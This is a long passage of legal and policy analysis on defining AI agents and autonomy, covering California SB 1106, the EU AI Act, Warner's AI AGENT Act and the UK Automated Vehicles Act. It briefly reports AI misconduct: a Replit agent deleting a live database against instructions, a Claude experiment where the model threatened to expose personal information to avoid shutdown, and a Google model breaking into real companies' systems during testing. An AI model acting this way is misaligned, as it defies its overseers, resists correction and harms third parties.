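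A statute could also copy the form of these definitions, which name the outcome and the conditions of the test. It could regulate any system that, as sold and in specified tests, changes its actions to keep producing a listed outcome. The legislature would choose the kinds of outcome, and an agency would write the tests. This wording is clumsier than "pursues goals", but developers could find out in advance whether their systems were covered. Thermostats and chess engines would be exempt because the legislature would not list a warm room or a checkmate as an outcome. The statute might well cover a language model with a browser and a bank account.

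## Defining an AI agent by a list of features

Legislators and public bodies mostly define an AI agent by a list of features, such as splitting a task into steps, running code or spending money. Inspectors can check many of these features by looking at a system's tools and permissions, much more easily than they can determine its goals. But someone has to choose the features, and a single word in the definition can exempt a whole class of products.

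### California's SB 1106

In the summer of 2026, California's Senate Bill 1106 went through two lists of features defining an AI agent. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it in February as a bill about data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 on May 19, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Data brokers* (2026). On June 11 Cabaldon replaced the bill's contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence", so the Senate never voted on the definition.

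The bill put almost no duties on companies. It mainly directed the state's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when making recommendations about threats to critical infrastructure. The bill's definition mattered more than the duties because later laws could reuse it. *SB 1106* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, notes that California's definition of AI took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 code sections eighteen months later.

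The June text covered only "stochastic" AI, which means AI whose outputs depend partly on chance. To count as agentic, such a system had to be capable of all of the following, alone or together with other agentic AI:

- Working toward "multistep or abstract objectives" by dividing up tasks as it goes or delegating them. This could include changing its behavior because of results, without the user's instruction or consent.
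- Carrying out actions or tasks, running code externally, using outside tools, making purchases, or getting into accounts that require a login.
- "Egressing", or getting out of, the network or shell of the AI system or its user. A shell is a program that passes typed commands to a computer.

The text also excluded any system that could respond only to direct prompts and instructions and had no network egress or shell access.

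The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group, supported the bill on condition that the definition changed. It objected that "stochastic" describes how today's language models work, whereas some agents on the market work differently and may be just as risky. Enforcement agencies would also have to establish how stochastic a system is before any duty applied. A developer might also escape the definition by setting a language model always to choose its most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness.

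CAIDP also objected to the word "all". A system that carried out tasks on its own and used outside services would fall outside the definition if it did not also leave its network. Experts, however, describe agents as having one or more typical features to varying degrees. Finally, CAIDP thought that a definition based on details such as network egress and purchases would miss some agents now and more later.

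CAIDP's own text joined its conditions with "or", so a system could qualify by working toward a goal with little or no human intervention, by dividing up and delegating tasks as in the June text, or by taking actions and using tools for a user. But these conditions applied only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so a single agent with access to a company's bank account would not be agentic AI. The text also did not explain what an agent was.

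### AI agents and agentic AI

The requirement of several agents matches a distinction in the OECD's February 2026 report on academic definitions, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. In the passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, an AI agent senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, uses tools when they help it reach a particular goal, and adjusts when circumstances change. Agentic AI usually means several such agents working together. They divide up a complex objective and pursue it for a long time in less predictable settings, with very little human supervision.

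This is a reasonable way to sort the academic literature but would be a poor threshold for a law about risk. A developer could avoid the law by giving one agent the work of five. Splitting a harmless task among several agents would also bring a product closer to being covered.

The committee's staff started from the OECD's wording and removed this problem. Their text would cover an AI system with even a single agent if it could break down tasks, adjust as conditions change, and "select, direct, or execute actions" in pursuit of complex goals, whether "autonomously or semi-autonomously". They did not define "agents" either.

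They rewrote the June text because they considered it "neither simple nor broad". They argued that a definition should be simple because people's duties and liability can depend on it, and businesses and courts should not have to analyze a system's design to find out whether a law applies. It should be broad because legislators can more easily narrow a broad term for a particular law than expand a narrow one. It should also describe what a system does, because definitions based on how a system works go out of date.

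That is good advice for an umbrella term that imposes no duties, but it is riskier if a later law uses the same term to decide who gets lighter treatment. If a legislature exempted every system that is not agentic, a broad definition of "agentic" would leave few systems exempt, and its vagueness would make it unclear which ones. The legislature could narrow the term at that point, but it would then have to decide precisely which systems count as agentic, which the umbrella definition had left open.

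### The July rewrite and the end of the bill

Cabaldon did not adopt the staff's wording. He supplied a new definition, which the committee approved 12 to 0. It dropped "stochastic" and covered any AI system that meets these conditions:

- It can pursue multistep or abstract goals "by independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them".
- It adjusts its behavior based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent".
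- It can "act in the world", for example by executing code, using external tools, making purchases or accessing accounts that require a login.

The committee kept the exclusion for systems that only respond to direct prompts, with slightly different wording. It also added agentic AI to an annual inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies.

The list of examples ends with "operating outside its own", with no noun after "own". The July 2 version, which GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces, still has this gap. The missing word may have been "network" or "environment", since the June text had a condition about leaving the network or shell. The omission would probably have made little difference in court, because the items are only examples of acting in the world, but it is an awkward flaw in a definition written for other laws to reuse.

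The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. The committee's official results list, *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), gives the outcome as "Hold in committee" but no reason for it. Bills that fail to advance at this stage at the end of a session are effectively dead, according to the *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties. The outcome is not good evidence that anyone rejected the definition, because no organization had registered opposition at the July hearing and legislators widely use these cost hearings to reduce the number of bills.

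### Four systems under four definitions

One way to compare these texts is to apply them to the same products. Consider four:

- A chat model that returns text and has no tools.
- A coding agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. It works in a container, a sealed-off software environment, with no network access.
- A trading bot that uses a trained model to forecast prices. It splits a large order into many small trades and changes their timing as prices move, but it always makes the same trade when given the same data.
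- A travel agent, in the software sense, that has a browser and a payment card but asks its user for consent before every step.

Each product contains only one agent, if it contains any.

| System | June text | CAIDP's text | Committee staff's text | July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model without tools | Out: no "egressing" | Out: no "multiple coordinated AI agents" | Unclear: it can "select" actions for a user | Out: cannot "act in the world" |
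| Coding agent in a container | Probably out: no "egressing" | Out, for the same reason | In: can "execute actions" | In: "executing code" |
| Deterministic trading bot | Out: not "stochastic" | Out, for the same reason | In: can "adapt to changing conditions" | In: "independently breaking them into tasks" |
| Agent that asks before every step | In: acting without consent is optional | Out, for the same reason | In: "semi-autonomously" | Probably out: waits for "consent" |

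CAIDP's text excludes all four systems because they lack a second agent, even though CAIDP wanted to prevent systems from being excluded for lacking one feature. The staff's text could instead cover too much. A chat model that helps someone plan a house move can decompose the task, adapt when the person reports a delay, and select what to do next, so only the undefined word "agents" would exclude it.

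The definition and the exclusion in the June text do not match, as the coding agent shows. The agent uses the shell inside its container but does not get out of it, so it probably fails the definition's egress condition. The exclusion does not cover the agent either, because it applies only to systems without shell access. The agent is therefore outside the law only because it does not meet the definition. A court might well read "egressing the shell" differently, since the phrase has no settled meaning.

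The July text works better for the coding agent and the trading bot, but it is unclear about systems that ask for consent. A system that stops for consent before every step does not adjust its behavior "rather than waiting", so it seems to fall outside the definition. But the definition covers what a system *can* do, and a system can proceed without asking if the user can turn the consent requests off in a menu. Whether the system counts as an agent would then depend on whether the developer had removed that option.

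The July exclusion also protects fewer products than it seems to. A chatbot that can search the web has network egress, so it cannot use the exclusion even if it only answers questions. If it searches again after the first search finds nothing useful, it arguably meets the main definition too. The phrase "only responds to direct prompts" fits the coding agent about as well as the chat model, because a person starts both by typing an instruction. The limits on network and shell access account for nearly all of the distinction between them, and are also the easiest parts to check.

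### Definitions with a specific legal role

SB 1106 tried to define agents for any later purpose, but a definition with a single legal effect can be much looser. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which gives electronic signatures and contracts legal force, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances. The agent must act or respond at least partly "without review or action by an individual" at the time.

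This definition is broad enough to include the trading bot and a web shop's checkout program that accepts an order overnight, whether or not the program plans, learns or has goals. The travel agent would not qualify for a step that its user had just reviewed.

The definition's breadth does little damage because classification as an electronic agent has limited legal consequences. Under the act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The classification does not exempt a program from safety rules or impose duties on its developer, so companies have little reason to fight over the definition.

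Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) uses "agent" in its older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf with permission. The discussion draft, released on June 29, defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform. The authorization must work in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the proposal became a numbered bill in July.

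According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let these agents act for their users on fair terms. The agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keep real-time records of their actions, and avoid acting to the user's detriment. They could not delegate their authority without the user's specific permission.

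The category thus depends on a program's relationship with its user and hardly at all on its design. A program stops being a custodial user agent when its user withdraws permission, even if the program itself hasn't changed. The travel agent could qualify even though it asks for consent at every step, because the draft sets no minimum level of independence. The coding agent would not qualify, because its container keeps it from reaching a platform.

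Developers would also want to be in this category, because it brings a right of access. To get that right, they would have to register and show their authorization, so the FTC would not have to search for agents whose makers denied being covered. A favored category for passive systems would also attract applicants, but passivity is harder to prove than authorization. However, Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, an article on the draft, notes that technical prerequisites such as secure interactions between agents and platforms are not yet in place.

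A summary from the same office shows why it helps to avoid a general definition. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts autonomously "or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and makes decisions with minimal human oversight to serve a defined goal. Apart from the word "AI", this description also fits a thermostat. Such breadth does no harm in a summary, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) does not include "AI agent" among the key defined terms.

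### Four kinds of error

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, March 2026) compares how eleven sources, none of them from China, describe agentic AI. It finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition in major treaties, statutes or regulations. The EU AI Act, the only binding law among the eleven, covers agents through its general definition of AI systems. The other sources are mostly guidance from public bodies, along with a Bank of Singapore press release and an academic paper.

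Osmond and Jego used the documentation of six AI developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, as their benchmark. They found four recurring errors in the sources.

Osmond and Jego call one of these anthropomorphism. Guidance from New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". Osmond and Jego reply that a language model only predicts text, and that such vocabulary draws regulators' attention to the machine's supposed judgment and away from the developer's choices about tools and data. Their warning about regulators' attention is sound, but it does not depend on their view of what models do. The partial maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered from a model suggest that predicting text may involve a good deal of internal structure. A statute can also use "decides" to mean that a system selects an action, without implying that it deliberates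 as a person would.

Another error is to equate agentic AI with several cooperating agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a European Commission report, the OECD report and CAIDP's text all do this. Osmond and Jego point out that one model with tools and permission to change a live database can do more damage than several models that only exchange messages. This is their most useful criticism for a drafter, who can act on it by deleting specific words.

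They also object to descriptions of agents that "learn" and "remember". In a standard deployment, the model's parameters are fixed, and the surrounding software saves text from earlier sessions and adds it to later prompts. They say a law that treated this as learning might require a new assessment when "the system has not changed at all". That is true of the model but doubtful for the AI system as a whole. If a purchasing agent saves a note that a manager always approves orders under $5,000, it may behave differently the next day even though its parameters are the same.

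The fourth error Osmond and Jego allege is treating autonomy as a matter of degree, as much of current law and policy does. They argue that a chatbot becomes an agent when a developer wraps the model in a scaffold that runs in a loop, not because people gradually become less involved. On this view, an older, smaller model in such a loop may have a lot of agency, while a very advanced model that only writes text has none.

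This is a good account of how developers build agents, and it gives an inspector something definite to look for, but it does not show that autonomy has no degrees. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action. A developer can require confirmation for every action, for payments above $100, or for nothing. The loop can stop after two rounds or run for a week. A regulator would want to treat products with these different settings very differently, even though they share the same structure. Osmond and Jego also call some systems "highly agentic" and others limited in their agency, which implies that agency comes in degrees.

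The loop also doesn't separate agents from everything else. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater and reads the temperature again. A chatbot that calls a calculator and uses the answer has both a loop and a tool. A law that relied on structure alone would therefore cover too much, and would still need a list of tools or effects that matter. A sensible approach is to require the loop and the power to act for entry into the category, then vary duties according to permissions and supervision. The committee staff in California would object that a definition based on today's architecture will become outdated. "Stochastic" suggests that they are right to worry, although a condition about carrying out actions should last longer than one about how a model produces its outputs.

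Osmond and Jego's own definition has some of the faults they criticize. It covers systems that pursue goals by perceiving, planning and acting through tools "with minimal human intervention", so it again relies on mental vocabulary and a matter of degree. It also describes agentic systems as operating within their instructions and guardrails. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without approval. Read literally, the definition would not count that system as agentic while it was disobeying its instructions, which is when a regulator would most want the definition to apply.

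They blame the errors on drafting without engineers but provide no evidence about who drafted the texts. One of the eleven comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency. Relying on developers' documentation is also risky, because the companies that would bear the duties would supply the definition.

### Regulating conduct instead

"You Might Be a Robot", a 2020 article in the *Cornell Law Review* by legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, argues that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies are varied and change quickly. That would help explain why the definitions above fail. The article faults California's law on online bots for defining "bot" so broadly that it might cover people who rely on their smartphones. US vehicle safety standards are too narrow, because they assume a human driver and could exclude machines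 that drive better than people.

Casey and Lemley mainly advise regulating verbs rather than nouns, which means prohibiting or requiring conduct whoever or whatever carries it out. If the law must distinguish robots from other things, they would rather have courts decide case by case than have legislators write a definition. Where a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

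Another California bill by Cabaldon roughly followed the main advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that the bill responded to large numbers of AI-generated messages to public agencies, including more than 20,000 comments opposing an air-quality rule in Southern California. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), makes it unlawful to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI or "autonomous agents" to take part themselves, as long as the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.

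The same law provides that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots are not "persons" with rights to request records or speak at meetings. It defines artificial intelligence but not autonomous agents. It does not need to define agents, because it excludes them and chat models alike.

Legislators could handle many of the harms that worry them this way. A statute could require a company to get a customer's approval before software spends the customer's money, whether or not the software counts as an agent. The actions listed in SB 1106, such as making purchases and accessing accounts, would work well as a list of regulated conduct.

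But some legal tools require a definition of the systems they cover. The FTC cannot run a register of agents without knowing which systems to register, and a California agency could not have completed the inventory in SB 1106 without deciding which of its products belonged in it. Exemptions also require a definition. Under Aguirre's safe harbor for passive AI, a court must decide whether a system was passive before it knows whether the injured person has to prove fault. Conduct rules can reduce the number of cases that depend on the category, but they cannot resolve the remaining ones.

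Leaving the definition to courts would also defeat much of the purpose of a safe harbor, since a developer wants to know before release whether it qualifies. Casey and Lemley's fallback, in which a regulator writes a temporary definition, suits a safe harbor better. In the United States, since *Loper Bright*, the legislature would have to delegate that power expressly. The legislature could set the purpose of the category and the kinds of action that matter, then have the regulator maintain a list of the tools and permissions that exclude a system from the category. A developer could check its product against the current list at any time, but would have to accept that the list might change.

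## "Varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not define an AI agent. It uses the word "autonomy" in Article 3(1), which defines an "AI system" and so determines what most of the Act applies to. Under this definition, an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps to separate AI from other software, and nearly everything that people call AI satisfies it. It does not create a scale of duties that increase with autonomy.

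### The seven elements of the definition

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, July 2025) divides the Act's definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Element | The Commission's reading | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | Almost nothing |
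| Varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Systems that work only under full manual control |
| May be adaptive after deployment | Can learn while in use, but need not | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encode, or that one can deduce from behavior | No examples given |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based methods | Simpler traditional software |
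| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions and the like | No examples given |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data or other software | No examples given |

A system does not have to show all seven elements of the definition throughout its life. One that learned from data during development still counts as an AI system even if its parameters never change afterwards.

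### How little autonomy is enough

Recital 12, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, explains "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to work without human intervention. The European Commission describes a range from systems whose every function people operate by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. The recital excludes only the fully manual systems.

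A system can depend on a person for its input and still have enough independence to qualify, as long as it generates the output itself. The Commission's example is an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. If a person types in facts and the program produces a recommendation, the program qualifies because nobody specified that recommendation exactly. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that responds only when someone asks it a question also qualifies.

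The four products that California's draft definitions treated differently would all meet the Act's autonomy condition. Even the travel agent that asks for consent before every step first works out what to propose. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise read "varying levels" as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones.

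The European Commission's examples of AI systems include a spam filter and a self-driving car, but its guidelines do not rank the two by autonomy or provide a scale, unit or cut-off for doing so. The technical standard ISO/IEC 22989 ranks levels of automation, and Nannini and colleagues use its fifth level to define full autonomy. The Commission quotes the same standard on the meaning of inference but does not use its levels.

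One sentence in the guidelines requires "some reasonable degree" of independence, whereas the recital requires only "some degree". The Commission might have developed "reasonable" into a threshold, but it does not explain what an unreasonable degree would be, and its examples suggest that very little independence is enough.

The guidelines come closest to ranking levels of autonomy when they discuss outputs. They state that predictions, content, recommendations and decisions need different amounts of human involvement, and that a recommendation becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. That distinction is useful for a law about agents, but it does not affect whether something is an AI system, because all four kinds of output qualify.

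The European Commission also writes that AI systems "are not passive", because they influence their surroundings. By this usage, even a chat model without tools is not passive. A law offering lighter duties for "passive AI systems" would need to define "passive" itself. Otherwise, a court that used the EU's meaning might find that no system qualified.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" goes back to the OECD. Its 2019 definition of an AI system ended with a separate sentence stating that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The 2023 revision kept a separate sentence, but changed it to state that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. This is true and harmless as a remark about AI systems in general.

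The EU turned the general remark that AI systems vary in autonomy into one of the conditions that each individual system has to meet. California did much the same. Its definition of AI covers a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". But a single system's autonomy often doesn't vary. A spam filter, for example, works with the same independence every day. Read literally, California's definition would cover a product with an adjustable autonomy setting and exclude one that always runs unattended. A court would be unlikely to accept that result. The obvious way to avoid it is to adopt the Commission's reading, under which any level of autonomy above zero is enough, though almost every system then meets the condition.

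### What keeps simple software out

A thermostat can run all winter without anyone touching it, so it has plenty of independence from people. It falls outside the Act because it does not meet the inference element of the definition. Recital 12 excludes systems that, like a thermostat, automatically carry out rules written solely by people.

The European Commission gives further examples of software with no capacity to infer, or too little:

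- a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month, or a dashboard that charts total and average sales
- a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with predefined rules, without learning from data
- a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be last week's average, or that a share price will equal its historical average
- a weather simulation that uses machine learning to approximate cloud processes and so run faster
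- a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and share out power and bandwidth, about as well as established methods do

Some of the systems the Commission excludes need less human involvement than a chatbot does. The satellite system has to respond to demand in real time, so presumably nobody approves each change. The Commission excludes it, without relying on the autonomy element, because its adjustments improve computational performance and do not change its decision-making "in an intelligent way".

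The guidelines draw the boundary inconsistently. They list search and optimization methods among the techniques that make something AI, then exclude the chess program, which works by searching. They also exclude systems that speed up well-established methods such as linear regression, and treat many years of use as a sign that software does only "basic data processing". A method's age indicates little about what it can do or how much harm it might cause.

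The Act's definition of an AI system also does not depend on whether the system is an agent. The definition would probably cover a chess engine that learned to evaluate positions from data but not one with handwritten rules, although Orseau and colleagues' test could classify both as agents.

### Objectives and intended purpose

The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" might look like a test of goal-directedness. The European Commission describes explicit objectives as goals that developers encode directly, such as a cost to minimize or a reward to accumulate. It describes implicit objectives as goals that one can deduce from the system's behavior or underlying assumptions, and which may arise from training data or interaction with the environment.

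Implicit objectives resemble the goals attributed under Dennett's intentional stance, but the Act does not require the supposed goal to predict behavior well. Abel and colleagues observed that any behavior fits some goal, so a definition that accepts any deducible goal excludes nothing. Including explicit objectives does not make the definition more selective. Developers train a spam filter to mislabel as few emails as possible, which gives it an objective without making it an agent in any useful sense.

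The Act distinguishes these objectives from a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the European Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Achieving that purpose also depends on the documents it uses, the questions users may ask and how it fits into their work.

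The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems mostly depend on a system's intended purpose. This makes enforcement easier, because an inspector can find the intended purpose in the provider's documents, whereas identifying the system's objectives would require measurements that researchers still disagree about.

The disadvantage of classifying systems by purpose is that a system can pursue its objective in ways that no document mentions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's email. The model learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A purpose-based classification would put an agent that did this in the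 same category as one that didn't, because the provider would have described both in the same way.

### How the Act covers agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that existing definitions cover agents, which are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, roughly one that can competently do many different tasks. It usually has an interface too, which makes it an AI system. The Commission writes "typically" because people use "agent" for different things, and it calls its views on regulating agents "only preliminary".

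Nannini and colleagues consider the lack of a definition deliberate. Legislators regulated systems rather than architectures so that they would not have to keep updating the law. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They advise providers to start by listing everything an agent does and connects to, instead of trying to classify its design.

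Two of the paper's cases show how little autonomy affects whether the Act treats an agent as high-risk. One agent screens and ranks job applicants. Recruitment appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the provider has to meet the full set of high-risk requirements. Another agent writes code, runs tests, fixes errors and deploys the result to a test server. Its provider has to follow the Act's transparency rules, and possibly cybersecurity law if the code goes into a product. The first agent would stay high-risk even if a recruiter checked every ranking, and running unattended would not by itself make the second high-risk.

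The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on May 19, state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use listed in Annex III makes a system high-risk. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot take a system out of the category by adding oversight. Human involvement can help a provider only as evidence that the system's tasks are minor enough for an exemption. By contrast, Aguirre's safe harbor for passive AI would reduce a developer's liability for systems under direct human control.

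Under the draft, regulators would also assess linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if a developer has divided the system into harmless-looking parts.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single intended purpose. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category just by describing its agent's purpose narrowly. If the final version keeps this rule, many general-purpose agents could be high-risk by default,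 however closely people supervise them.

### Where the level of autonomy matters

The degree of autonomy does matter once a system is in a regulated category. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The European Commission also calls the level of autonomy an important consideration for providers designing oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on risk management would have providers consider the level of autonomy when they identify risks.

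A vague term does less harm here than it would in deciding who is exempt. If a provider misjudges its system's autonomy, the oversight may be inadequate, but the system is still classed as high-risk and the regulator can demand improvements. Providers still have little guidance on how to judge autonomy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the Act's harmonised standards had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

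Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to run largely without people. A proportionate rule would require the most supervision for the very agents that customers buy so that they don't have to supervise them.

The Act comes closest to categorising AI by autonomy in its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in this designation, but it has not published a level of autonomy that triggers it.

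Providers of these models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the code requires them to test models with tools and scaffolds, and to consider loss of control among the risks. These tests concern what a model can do as part of an agent, regardless of the purpose its provider states.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments dated July 8, did not change Article 3(1). The only existing definition it changed in Article 3 was that of a "safety component", which matters because AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products is high-risk. The new definition still depends on the AI's purpose and the consequences of its failure. For example, AI that serves only to automate something or make it more convenient is not a safety component unless its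 failure would endanger health and safety.

The amendments did not rewrite Article 14, but they allow the European Commission to limit how it applies to some products where other EU laws protect people at least as well. They also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products. Article 14's requirement to match oversight to autonomy therefore has not yet taken effect. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems still refers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system", so the threshold for autonomy remains low.

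### Opaque or deliberately broad?

Conventus Law's *EU*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, calls the definition "opaque" and finds that the guidelines make it worse. It objects that autonomy is a concept from philosophy rather than computer science, and that words like "varying" and "may" leave it unclear which elements a system must have. If autonomy means running without human intervention, Microsoft Word is autonomous, since nobody at Microsoft has to step in while a customer types. Linklaters would have preferred a presumption that, for now, only certain technologies such as machine learning count as AI.

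Defenders of the definition can reply that it only determines whether the Act can apply to a system. The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so the European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under it. Linklaters largely concedes that disputes about the edge of the definition will rarely matter in practice, because the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

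The defenders have the stronger argument about the gateway. But "varying levels of autonomy" works in the EU because so little depends on it, and it would be a poor test for an exemption, as would the umbrella term that California's committee staff wanted.

Sorting by use has its own weakness, because a model still in testing may have no intended purpose on the market for a regulator to examine. This weakness became more visible in 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The Commission told Soares that duties to manage systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation built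 around placing things on the market, so its powers over unreleased models are open to dispute.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify what they could require after such incidents, which might include limiting internet access until the provider solves the safety problems. An inspector could check whether a model has internet access without first deciding how autonomous it is.

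## Drawing a legal line at human involvement

Almost any independence from people counts as autonomy under the EU AI Act, so the term excludes very little. Some other laws set a real threshold, making a company's duties depend on who makes a decision, who is watching, or who could step in. A legal category that favored passive or supervised AI would need a similar test, and companies have already had years to find ways around some of the existing tests.

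### Control and monitoring in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has an unusually precise definition. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if it meets two conditions:

- The vehicle's equipment controls its motion, and no individual does.
- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

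A vehicle satisfies the Act's self-driving test if someone designed or adapted it intending that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if the vehicle can do so safely and legally using that feature. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The result can vary by location, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns.

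Whether a car counts as autonomous depends mostly on the monitoring condition. Many driver-assistance systems already steer, brake and accelerate, so the equipment arguably controls the car's motion. Such a car doesn't count as autonomous because a person is watching the road, ready to take over. The definition specifies what that person must watch and how soon they must be able to act, so reading a log after the journey would not count as monitoring.

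A person may also be able to intervene without having to monitor the driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is engaged. That person generally commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives. This protection has exceptions, because the vehicle may give its user notice to take over.

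Companies have to show that a vehicle meets the required standard before anyone can use it as an automated vehicle. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the vehicle needs authorisation and that the Act includes powers to gather information. It also says that automated vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can therefore test a vehicle's capability.

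Intention is easier for a company to control. A maker can stay out of the authorisation scheme by designing its feature for a supervising driver, even if the feature could drive without supervision. The Act makes this less attractive by restricting marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle drives itself. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, so little is known about how companies respond.

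It is useful to separate how a car is travelling from what its maker designed it to do. If a supervising driver falls asleep, the car is travelling autonomously, since nobody is monitoring it. But it fails the self-driving test because its maker didn't design it to travel unmonitored, so the driver gets no protection from prosecution.

### The SAE levels and Tesla

The engineering body SAE International publishes a better-known scale, which runs from Level 0 (no sustained automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and responds to hazards. At Level 3, the system does all the driving while engaged, but a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, as long as the car stays within set conditions.

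A driving system's level depends on the maker's design intent. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise get a robotaxi classified as a driver-assistance system by putting a test driver in it. But it leaves the classification largely to the maker. If the maker intends constant supervision, the system is at Level 2 even if the driver rarely has to intervene.

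Tesla classifies its driver-assistance system as Level 2. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles, which include reporting how often human drivers take over, start at Level 3, so they have not applied to Tesla customers using the system. The classification also keeps responsibility with the driver, and TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that this holds at all times. Use for 95% of trips shows that a Level 2 label indicates little about how much of the driving a person does. It does not prove that Tesla has misclassified the system, because a driver could supervise all of those trips attentively.

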